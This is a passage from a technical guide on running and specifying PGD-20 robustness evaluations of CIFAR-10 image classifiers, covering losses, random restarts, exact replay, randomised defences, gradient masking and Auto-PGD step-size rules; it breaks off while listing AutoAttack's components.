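On the second classifier, the cross-entropy and its gradient are almost zero, and the gradient can round to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to move in. Even when the gradient is large enough to use, the two losses give different directions, because cross-entropy raises all the wrong logits in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them, while the margin loss raises only the largest wrong logit.

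Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. For each loss they ran PGD with three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next. Of these six versions, the one with momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$ most often gave the lowest accuracy.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
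| Best fixed-step version | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin lowered the average by 4.4 points, about five times as much as replacing the fixed step with an adaptive one. These averages don't transfer directly to ordinary PGD-20, which has no momentum. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, which is why Croce and Hein prefer DLR even though the two losses have nearly equal averages with a fixed step.

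On a single well-behaved model, cross-entropy can be the stronger choice. In *cifar10 challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published an adversarially trained network and invited others to attack it. Their 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 47.04% with cross-entropy and 47.76% with the margin loss, a difference of 72 images. With FGSM, the margin loss was stronger, reducing accuracy to 54.92%, compared with 55.55% for cross-entropy. The specification therefore has to include the loss, even when nobody can predict which loss will reduce accuracy more.

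The name of the loss can also leave a setting unspecified. In *pgd attack*, the script that comes with the challenge, the CW loss stops rising once the wrong class leads by 50. With a cap of 0, the attack would stop optimizing an image as soon as the classifier got it wrong. That would hardly change the score on the attacked model, but it could make the saved images less effective against another model.

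### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) state in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that their 10-step test is untargeted and uses the true labels. A fixed target gives an attack fewer ways to succeed, but it can also keep the attack from switching back and forth between classes. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 92.7% after 40 targeted steps and 93.2% after 40 untargeted steps.

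Trying every wrong class in turn, and counting the image as broken if any attempt works, is much stronger and takes nine runs on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues list 53.07% under an attack of this kind, called MultiTargeted, for the TRADES network that scored 56.61% under 20 untargeted steps. The two attacks may differ in other settings too, so the choice of targets may not account for the whole 3.5-point difference. The specification of a targeted attack should include how the attacker picks the class and whether the score counts any error or only a misclassification as the chosen class.

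### Where the attack starts, and which image counts

The attack commonly starts at the unchanged image, at a uniformly random point in the box, or at the image plus a little Gaussian noise. TRADES uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 during training. Its training attack increases the difference between the model's outputs on the perturbed and clean images. At the clean image, that difference and its gradient are both zero, so the attack can't move without the noise. An attack on the cross-entropy loss for the true class doesn't have this problem.

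In a single run, neither a random start nor a start from the unchanged image is always stronger. A random start makes the score depend on the attack seed, and it lets each restart begin from a different point, whereas restarting from the unchanged image would only repeat the first run. The term "random start" doesn't fully specify the starting point, because the attack library CleverHans lets the user draw it from a smaller region than the budget allows.

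Restarts can lower the score but never raise it, since an image counts as broken if any run breaks it. Reporting the total number of runs per image is clearer than reporting the number of restarts, because "five restarts" could mean five runs or six.

Within each run, the scoring rule decides which of the 20 updated images counts:

- The last image only. This gives the highest score of the three rules or ties for it when the loss is the margin, and it is the simplest to implement.
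- The image with the highest loss. Under the margin loss or DLR, this image fools the classifier whenever any of the 20 does. Under cross-entropy it may not, since an image with a higher loss can still get the right answer.
- Any image that fools the classifier, as when the attack stops early. This always gives the lowest score or ties for it.

"Early stopping" often refers to ending training before the last epoch, so a paper that uses the term for the attack should make that clear.

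### Model mode and test images

Most CIFAR-10 networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the network's internal values. In train mode, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch. In eval mode, they use averages stored during training, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch. A PGD-20 test should use eval mode for both the gradients and the final prediction.

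If the attack computes its gradients in train mode but the scoring uses eval mode, the attack increases the loss of a slightly different classifier from the one being scored, which usually makes the score too high. In common libraries, each forward pass in train mode also updates the stored averages, so the attack gradually changes the model being tested.

Papers sometimes report the mode used to make adversarial examples for training. Pang and colleagues compared the two modes for this purpose and found that eval mode raised the clean accuracy of a small residual network from 82.52% to 83.48% and left its PGD-10 accuracy almost unchanged. A complete specification of the test attack must state separately which mode the attack uses.

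Choosing test images at random doesn't bias the score up or down, but a small sample makes it noisier. If a model's true score is near 50%, the score on a random sample of 1,000 images will be within about 3 points of it 95% of the time. With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1 point. The SecML-Torch tutorial loads just 20 images, which is enough to demonstrate the code, but each image changes the score by 5 points. When attacking the full test set takes too much compute, people can at least attack the same images. Croce and colleagues fixed a random set of 5,000 ImageNet images and published their identifiers.

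### What the TRADES evaluation pins down

TRADES is a useful test case because many later papers compare their methods with it. For CIFAR-10, the experiments section of *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* specifies an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, 20 steps and a step size of 0.003. Zhang and colleagues' code page adds the trained network, the 10,000 test images as a fixed array with pixels from 0 to 1, the PyTorch version (0.4.1) and the name of the evaluation script, `pgd_attack_cifar10.py`.

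The experiments section doesn't give the start, the number of restarts, the scoring rule or the model mode for this attack, so anyone repeating it has to take them from the script. Copying them from the paper's training attack would be wrong, because that attack uses 10 steps of 0.007, the small Gaussian start and a different loss.

The paper also reports that Mądry's model reaches 47.04% under the 20-step attack with a step of 0.003. The challenge page gives the same figure for its own 20-step attack, whose published recipe used a step of 2/255. The results could match exactly by chance, but one figure was more likely taken from the other source, so the match isn't evidence that the two step sizes are equally strong.

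### Exact replay as a test of the specification

Rerunning the attack from the written specification alone shows whether the specification is complete. If it is, and the computation is deterministic, both runs give the same prediction for each of the 10,000 images.

Comparing only the total scores can miss differences between runs. If 30 images fail only in the first run and 30 others fail only in the second, the scores match although 60 outcomes differ. A successful replay finds the same adversarial examples again, so it shows that the reported attack produces the reported score but doesn't make the robustness estimate tighter.

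Two runs must first use the same model file. The *cifar10 challenge* page gives a SHA-256 digest for its network, a 64-character string that changes if any bit of the file changes. Its configuration file records the budget, the number and size of the steps, the start and the loss. The only seeds it lists are for training, so these settings alone don't determine the attack's random starts.

A change in batch order is a common reason for a replay to fail. The random number generator produces one sequence, and each image receives the next numbers in it. Shuffling the images therefore gives each one a different start, even with the same seed. Skipping images that the model already gets wrong also changes the start of every image after the first one skipped. The safest remedy is to draw all the starts once, in dataset order, and save them.

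Graphics processors can also make two runs differ. They add many numbers in parallel, sometimes in an order that varies between runs, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. Croce and colleagues note that this doesn't affect their accuracy figures on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, but those tests only classify fixed images, while PGD changes the image using the sign of each gradient entry. If an entry changes from +0.000000001 to −0.000000001, PGD moves that colour value down by 2/255 instead of up. The two runs are then 4/255 apart at that value, a quarter of the box width, and every later gradient can differ. Most images will probably still have the same outcome, but borderline ones may not.

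Library versions can change results even without an attack. When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to RobustBench, the same model's clean accuracy on 5,000 images varied by up to 0.16 percentage points (eight images) between versions of PyTorch and its image library, torchvision. They suspect small changes in preprocessing steps such as resizing, and now fix both versions. They saw nothing similar on the other datasets. A new version may also produce different random numbers from the same seed, which is another reason to save the starts themselves.

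When a replay fails, it helps to compare the two runs in the order in which the computation happens:

1. The digest of the model file.
2. The predictions on the clean images.
3. The starting points.
4. The images after the first update.
5. The final images and predictions.

The first mismatch narrows down the cause. For example, if the clean predictions already differ, the cause is the model, its mode or the preprocessing, rather than the attack settings.

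Saved adversarial images let others verify the reported score without computing gradients. The challenge's scoring script checks that every image stays within the perturbation limit, then runs the original model on it once. This check can't establish whether the written recipe would produce those images.

### A specification to copy

This example describes one PGD-20 run with the usual CIFAR-10 settings. The file name, hardware and software versions are illustrative.

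| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | `wrn34-10-seed0.pt`, training seed 0, full SHA-256 digest in `model.sha256` |
| Test images | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, in their original order |
| Input scale | Pixels from 0 to 1; normalisation inside the model |
| Norm and budget | $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ |
| Goal | Untargeted, using true labels |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on the logits |
| Steps | 20 signed-gradient steps of 2/255, with no momentum |
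| Projection | After every step, first to the budget, then to the range from 0 to 1 |
| Start | Uniform between −8/255 and 8/255 for each colour value, then clipped to the range from 0 to 1 |
| Runs per image | 1 |
| Early stopping | None |
| Scoring rule | Correct only if the model is right on both the clean image and the image after step 20 |
| Model mode | Eval, for gradients and predictions |
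| Attack seed | 0; all starts drawn on the CPU in dataset order and saved in `starts.npy` |
| Batches | 100 images, without shuffling |
| Computation | 32-bit floating point, deterministic operations on, one NVIDIA A100 |
| Software | PyTorch 2.7.1, torchvision 0.22.1, attack script saved with the results |
| Saved results | Clean and attacked predictions for every image, and the final images as 32-bit arrays |

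## Re-running the attack on the same model from new random starts

The specification above fixes one starting point for each image. Re-running the attack with a new seed gives each image a different starting point. Combining several runs can lower the score by an amount that depends on how many images the attack breaks from some starting points but not from others.

### Why the start matters

The starting point determines which local maximum of the loss a run reaches. Suppose a single colour value can be offset by −8 to 8, in units of 1/255, and the loss is lowest at an offset of 3.2 and rises on both sides. A run that starts above 3.2 ends at 8, and one that starts below it ends at −8. If the classifier mislabels the image only at 8, a run from a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 4.8/16, or 0.3.

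The loss can have many peaks over 3,072 colour values. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starts around the same image and compared the end points. These were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points, so they were separate peaks rather than parts of one plateau.

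Two runs therefore usually end at quite different images, but the score can still be the same. If every peak around an image is high enough to fool the classifier, or none is, the outcome is the same from any start. The start affects the outcome only when some peaks are high enough and others are not.

### From one image to a score

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one run from a random start breaks image $i$. It depends on the model and on all the attack settings, including the loss and the number of steps. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as broken, so $p_i=1$.

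Image $i$ survives one run with probability $1-p_i$. The expected accuracy after one run is the average of these probabilities over the $n$ test images:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_1]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Now run the attack $R$ times in all, with independent starts, and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. To survive, the image has to survive every run, so its probabilities multiply:

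$$\mathbb{E}[A_R]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^R.$$

(The starts do have to be independent. Code that resets the attack seed before each run just repeats the first run $R$ times.)

As $R$ grows, $(1-p_i)^R$ shrinks towards 0 for every image with $p_i>0$ and stays at 1 for the rest, so the score falls towards the share of images that this attack never breaks. Robust accuracy can be even lower, because an image may have an adversarial example that PGD doesn't reach from any start.

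Suppose that of 10,000 test images, 5,000 always fail, 4,500 never fail and 500 each fail with probability 0.3 in each run. One run leaves 4,500 + 350 = 4,850 images correct on average. With more runs, fewer of the 500 uncertain images stay correct in every run.

| Runs per image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain images still correct | 350 | 245 | 172 | 84 | 14 | 0.4 |
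| Expected accuracy | 48.5% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 45.8% | 45.1% | 45.0% |

### Why close agreement between runs proves little

Repeating the single run in this example gives almost the same score every time. Each uncertain image contributes a variance of $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, so the number of correct images has a variance of $500\times0.21=105$ and a standard deviation of about 10 images, or 0.10 percentage points. Typical scores would be 48.4%, 48.5% and 48.6%, but combining ten runs gives 45.1%, which is more than 30 standard deviations lower.

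The scores agree because each one averages over thousands of images, and the luck mostly cancels out. In general,

$$\operatorname{Var}[A_1]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\le\frac{1}{4n},$$

so with 10,000 images the standard deviation can never exceed 0.5 points, however unreliable the attack is. In the extreme case every image has $p_i=0.5$. Single runs then score 50%, give or take half a point, while ten combined runs score about 0.1%. An attack that never breaks anything agrees with itself perfectly.

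The spread does contain some information, but it needs scaling up. Subtracting the two-run formula from the one-run formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A_1]-\mathbb{E}[A_2]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)=n\operatorname{Var}[A_1].$$

The expected gain from a second run is therefore the variance of a single run's score multiplied by the number of test images. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1025 points, or 0.001025 as a fraction, so the expected gain is $10{,}000\times0.001025^2\approx0.0105$. This is the fall of 1.05 points between the first two columns of the table.

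A few runs give only a rough estimate of the variance, so comparing the saved predictions image by image is better. Two runs in the example disagree on about 210 images, although their total scores usually differ by less than 0.3 points. The second run breaks about 105 images that the first missed.

### Averaging runs or taking the worst case

Averaging the scores of ten separate runs estimates $\mathbb{E}[A_1]$. This is useful for predicting the score another person will get from a single run, or how often an attacker with one attempt per image fails. More runs make the average more precise, but they don't bring it closer to robust accuracy.

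Taking the worst case for each image estimates $\mathbb{E}[A_R]$. This is the right way to bound robust accuracy, since it doesn't matter which run found the adversarial example. It also fits the white-box threat model, because the attacker can try as many starts as they like before using the result.

Keeping the lowest of the ten total scores also gives a valid bound, but it ignores images that the model misclassified only in the other nine runs. In the example, the lowest total would be about 48.3%, compared with 45.1% for the worst case per image. The SecML-Torch tutorial provides functions for the per-image version. One computes accuracy across a set of runs, and another selects the highest-loss adversarial image for each test image.

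### Where new starts changed little

Mądry and colleagues attacked five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 random starts each, on a network with standard training and on an adversarially trained one. They let every run continue until the loss levelled off. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks may exist.

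Ten images are too few to rule out a few hundred uncertain ones in a test set of 10,000. Tightly clustered losses also don't determine $p_i$ if they fall on both sides of the point where the classifier starts to err. And a 20-step run may stop before its loss has levelled off, in which case the result can depend more on the starting point.

Croce and colleagues measured the variation over far more images, using the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and their fixed sample of 5,000 ImageNet images. They ran AutoAttack, a stricter ensemble of attacks, with four attack seeds on each of four robust models.

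| Test set and norm | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.82% | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 78.80% | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 28.84% | 0.018 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 25.31% | 0.010 |

On the first model, 0.016 points corresponds to between one and two images. By the variance formula, combining two seeds would lower the score by about 0.03 points. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four seeds, but it is far below the 1.05 points in the worked example. The figures may understate how much PGD-20 varies, because AutoAttack makes several different attempts on each image and so leaves fewer images with uncertain results.

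Other checks use restarts to test comparisons between models. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied image models that subtract one attention map from another to cancel noise. Their main results average the attack's success rate over several runs. When they instead gave PGD three random starts per image, the success rates rose, as expected, but the models with differential attention were still more vulnerable to small perturbations than those with standard attention.

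*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for 20 image encoders under a 10-step $\ell_2$ attack. The rankings with one restart and with five had a Spearman correlation above 0.97, where 1 means identical order. In that paper, "five restarts" means ten PGD runs, five at each of two step sizes, plus a single-step attack. A stable ranking helps people choose between models, but all the scores could still be too high by a similar amount.

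### Where new starts changed a lot

Mądry and colleagues found that restarts mattered on MNIST. They attacked their adversarially trained network, which had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, with a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01.

| Steps per run | Runs per image | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

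The differences are large relative to the number of images that the attack breaks, though small relative to an accuracy of about 90%. A single 40-step run broke about 560 initially correct images out of 10,000, while the strongest version broke about 950. The single run therefore missed at least two in five of the images that PGD could break.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) report a larger drop in an appendix to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially trained a network on small ImageNet images and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step attack. A single run of 100 steps lowered this only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then lowered it to 52.9% using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.

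The restarts may not explain the whole 4.5-point drop. Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, so the sampling error is about 3 points either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no single-run score on the same images. Croce and colleagues list the network at 54.92% under AutoAttack on the full test set. The restarts probably did find a good number of new adversarial examples, but the 1,000 images may also have been slightly harder than average. The attack with restarts used 100,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 for one run of PGD-20.

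Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) report the largest effects in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They tested training methods that take little compute and that other researchers had proposed as defences. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two clean images. On MNIST they used 1,000 random test images and a budget of 76.5 brightness levels, or 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

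| Training | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first two columns differ in both the number and the size of the steps, so only the last two isolate the effect of restarts. New starts alone lowered accuracy under attack by 34 points for logit squeezing and 25 for clean logit pairing, compared with 4.7 for adversarial training. The first column alone would have made logit squeezing look substantially more robust than it was.

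### What separates the two groups

Restarts help when many images have a $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and that depends a lot on the shape of the loss. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit squeezing and clean logit pairing can leave the surface full of local peaks. They also attacked individual images from 10,000 starts on the network with clean logit pairing. On some images, only an unusually good start reached a loss of log 10, above which a ten-class classifier is certain to be wrong. Histograms of the losses reached look quite unlike the tight clusters that Mądry and colleagues saw.

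The number of restarts also matters, because a handful is unlikely to detect a very small $p_i$. Suppose three starts in 10,000 break an image. Ten runs would have a 0.3% chance of finding at least one of them, and 10,000 runs would have a 95% chance. On a model with many such images, a plot of accuracy against restarts would look almost flat over the first ten runs.

If an image survives $R$ runs, its $p_i$ is below about $3/R$ with 95% confidence. Ten runs are too few for this approximation, and the exact limit is 0.26. The attack could therefore still succeed in about a quarter of runs on an image that survived ten. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take a thousand runs.

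The small effects above come from three or five restarts or from a stronger ensemble, and the large ones mostly come from 1,000 or more restarts or from MNIST, so they don't contradict each other. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, a second or third start will probably change the score by well under a percentage point, but this may not hold for a new kind of defence.

### More steps or more starts

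Running $K$ steps from each of $R$ starts requires $K\times R$ gradients per image, so the same computation can be used for longer runs or for more of them. Extra steps help when the loss is still increasing at the end of a run, while a new start helps when the run has already reached a local maximum where the loss is too low to cause a misclassification.

In the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, adding steps to a single 40-step run lowered accuracy more per extra gradient than adding restarts. Going from 40 to 100 steps took 60 more gradients per image and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Going from one 40-step run to 20 took 760 more and lowered it by 2.8 points. Most MNIST pixels are close to fully black or fully white, so they can move about 0.3 in only one direction. Crossing that range takes 30 steps, which leaves a 40-step run few to spare. The results don't compare steps and restarts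 at equal computation, because there is no result for a single run of 800 steps.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares restarts with a longer run that uses the same number of gradients. One of its CIFAR-10 networks, trained with adversarial training that also perturbs the weights, scored 53.92% after one run of 100 steps. With ten times as many gradients, a single run of 1,000 steps reduced this to 53.87%, and ten runs of 100 steps left it at 53.92%. Neither approach made much difference on this network, since the longer run broke just five more images in 10,000.

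Mosbach and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, fall in between. Most of the drop in accuracy came from using longer runs with larger steps. These reduced the accuracy of a network with logit squeezing from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 restarts reduced it further to 1.7%. For an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.6%, then to 6.7% with the restarts.

It therefore makes sense to lengthen the runs first, until extra steps stop lowering the score, and then use the remaining computation for new starts. A natural time to switch is when a run enters one of the loops that Doldo and colleagues found, because more steps can't help it after that but a new start might. Their method detects these loops and ends the run, which often cut the number of iterations by a factor of ten on several ImageNet models.

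Later runs can also skip every image that an earlier run has broken. In the worked example, this reduces the total for ten runs on 10,000 images from 100,000 image attacks to about 51,600. The starts should come from a saved list, as in an exact replay.

### Classifiers that are themselves random

Everything so far assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. Some defences add random noise to the image or the network's internal values during each classification. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that the usual definitions of accuracy and error then have to account for the classifier's randomness.

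Restarts become misleading on a model with noisy predictions. Suppose noise makes the classifier misclassify each image 5% of the time, independently on each trial, and an "attack" leaves the images unchanged. One trial gives an accuracy of 95%. With 20 trials, if an image counts as broken when the classifier gets it wrong on any of them, accuracy falls to $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, because the model's own noise is recorded as attack success. Submitting the clean images the same number of times, with the same scoring rule, exposes the problem.

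Wu, Pan and colleagues may have seen a milder form of this in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021). They ran nine attacks on a TRADES network and then added random noise of up to 8/255 to the attacked images before classifying them. Without the noise, accuracy was 53.09% under the strongest single attack and 53.06% in the worst case over all nine. With the noise, these figures were 54.22% and 53.02%. Some of that wider gap probably arose because each image faced nine draws of noise instead of one.

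The same experiment shows how noise can make a defence look strong when the attack is weak. Against FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, the noise raised the TRADES network's accuracy from 53.56% to 69.33%. FAB's images lie just past the point where the classifier errs, so a small random change often makes it label them correctly again. PGD keeps raising the loss after it has fooled the classifier, and the noise raised accuracy against it only from 55.83% to 56.03%.

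#### Averaging the gradient over the noise

Noise also interferes with the attack itself. Each gradient comes from one random version of the classifier, and the next prediction will come from another. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to attack the average loss. At every step the attacker draws $k$ fresh samples of the noise, $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_k$, and averages the gradients:

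$$g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f_{\omega_j}(x),y\big).$$

PGD then takes its step along the sign of $g$. If a gradient entry is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the correct sign only 63% of the time. Averaging ten draws raises this to 85%, and averaging 100 raises it to more than 99.9%. Averaging $k$ draws takes $k$ times as many gradients, so PGD-20 with $k=10$ needs 200 gradients per image.

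Addepalli and colleagues used this attack on their own randomised classifier, which adds noise to a layer of features and takes a majority vote over 100 samples. Accuracy was 54.00% under an ordinary 100-step attack, and 54.40%, 54.60% and 54.60% when the attack averaged gradients over 10, 50 and 100 draws. The averaged attacks were no stronger, which suggests that noise in the gradients wasn't protecting this model. This check isn't conclusive for every defence. Croce and colleagues cite work showing that gradient averaging can be insufficient, which is partly why they exclude randomised classifiers from RobustBench.

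#### Scoring a random classifier

If the classifier uses one draw of noise per prediction, a suitable replacement for robust accuracy is

$$R_{\text{random}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Pr_\omega\big[f_\omega(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The attacker chooses one changed image, and the score is the chance that the classifier gets it right on a new noise draw. The attacker can run the attack from several starts, estimate how often each resulting image fools the classifier, and keep the one that fools it most often. The final score then needs fresh noise draws. Reusing the draws that selected the image would favour images that happened to fool the classifier on those draws, making the model look worse than it is.

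A majority vote reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it. If the correct class wins 60% of individual draws and one other class wins the rest, that other class still wins a vote over 100 draws about 2% of the time. Addepalli and colleagues suggest drawing the noise vectors once and reusing them for every prediction. The classifier is then deterministic, so the ordinary definition of robust accuracy and the formula for restarts apply again. A white-box attacker should have access to those vectors as well as the rest of the model.

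Sometimes the chance of failure over repeated attempts is the relevant measure, because a real attacker may be able to submit the same image until the model misclassifies it. In that case the 36% in the earlier example fairly describes the system, though not its resistance to adversarial changes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They report that making a defence deterministic simplifies evaluation without weakening a truly robust defence. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* is more favourable to randomness, and describes randomised classifiers as plausibly safe in some applications that limit the size of the change or force the attacker to work in real time.

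## Checking whether 20 steps were strong enough

New random starts lower the score only if PGD can find an adversarial example from some of them. If the gradients are zero, or the loss steers every run towards a class that the attack can't reach, even a thousand starts may all fail. These cases need a different attack, and the right one depends on why PGD-20 failed.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

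PGD-20 usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $y$ is the true class. The model's probability for class $i$ is $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is also the derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\nabla_x\text{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

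The probabilities add up to 1, so $p_y-1=-\sum_{i\neq y}p_i$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x\text{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the true class and one wrong class. Its weight is the probability the model gives to that class. A very confident model gives the wrong classes almost no probability, so all the weights are close to zero.

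This would do no harm in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. But networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$ become zero. If the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 104, every weight is exactly zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

The problem starts at a much smaller lead, about 17, above which rounding makes $p_y$ exactly 1 and the first term of the first formula disappears. The attack then still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the true one. The earlier example with its logits multiplied by ten has a lead of 20, so it has this problem.

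Larger logits can therefore make a model look more robust without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published as a defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

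In their results on the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. It still classified 79.67% correctly under an attack on the cross-entropy loss with adaptive step sizes, but only 41.16% when the same attack used a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. The first attack therefore overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 38.51 percentage points.

### Other forms of gradient masking

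Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, in which the gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Masking can also come from a processing step that has no useful derivative. Rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real operation to compute the prediction but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a denoising filter, which the attacker can treat as returning its input unchanged during the backward pass because its output is close to its input.

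Sudden jumps in the output cause a different problem. The k-winners-take-all defence of Xiao and colleagues keeps only the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can change which activations are kept, so a gradient may no longer be accurate after one small step. This is the defence from the first section with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and Hein tested it with four attacks.

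| Attack | Uses gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Yes | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Yes | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | Yes | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | No | 20.44% |

FAB didn't break any images. Square Attack, a random search, did best although it used the least information. It should have been the weakest of the four on a model with useful gradients.

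### Steps that cycle and runs that pursue the wrong class

PGD can also fail when the gradients are accurate. Suppose the loss is highest when one colour value is offset by 5, in units of 1/255, and each step changes the offset by 2. From an offset of 4, following the gradient leads to 6, and the next step leads back to 4. More steps would repeat this loop, but a smaller step size could reach 5.

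A new random start may not help either, because once a value reaches the edge of the budget at 8, it can move only to 6, 4, 2 and so on, wherever it began. Doldo and colleagues suggest that the two-point loops described earlier have a similar cause, with the nearest adversarial example lying just outside the box and PGD repeatedly stepping past the best point on the edge.

Pursuing the wrong class usually weakens the attack more than cycling does. Suppose class A trails the true class by 2 logits, and the attack can gain at most 1.5 on it within the budget. Class B trails by 4, but the attack could gain 5. The model gives A about $e^2\approx7.4$ times the probability of B, so the cross-entropy gradient gives A's direction about 7.4 times the weight of B's. That weight grows as the attack closes the gap to A, and the run can end with the image still classified correctly. A run that targets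 B would get the image misclassified. If A is the runner-up at nearly every starting point, restarts will tend to fail the same way.

Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs on the DLR loss with nine targeted runs, one for each wrong class. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy on all 24 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255. The difference was between 0.5 and 3.4 points on 17 models and more than 5 points on the other seven. Some of the difference may be due to nine runs taking almost twice as many steps as five.

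### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

As noted earlier, Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them when progress stalls. Each update first takes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point $u$, then mixes that step with the previous move:

$$u=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(u-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

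Here $\eta$ is the current step size, and $\Pi$ applies both the budget and the valid pixel range. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm reviews the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of these checkpoints it halves the step size if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

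Each time the attack halves the step size, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. For a budget of 8/255, the first step size is 16/255. If 16 of the first 22 steps raised the loss, the success rate is 73% and the step size falls to 8/255. With 17 successes, the rate is 77% and the step size stays the same. After four halvings, the step size is 1/255.

The long first interval lets the attack explore the box before it concentrates on one region. Later checkpoints are closer together, so the attack can refine its position more quickly. The user sets only the number of steps.

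### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks. Its standard version runs them in this order:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one untargeted run of 100 steps.
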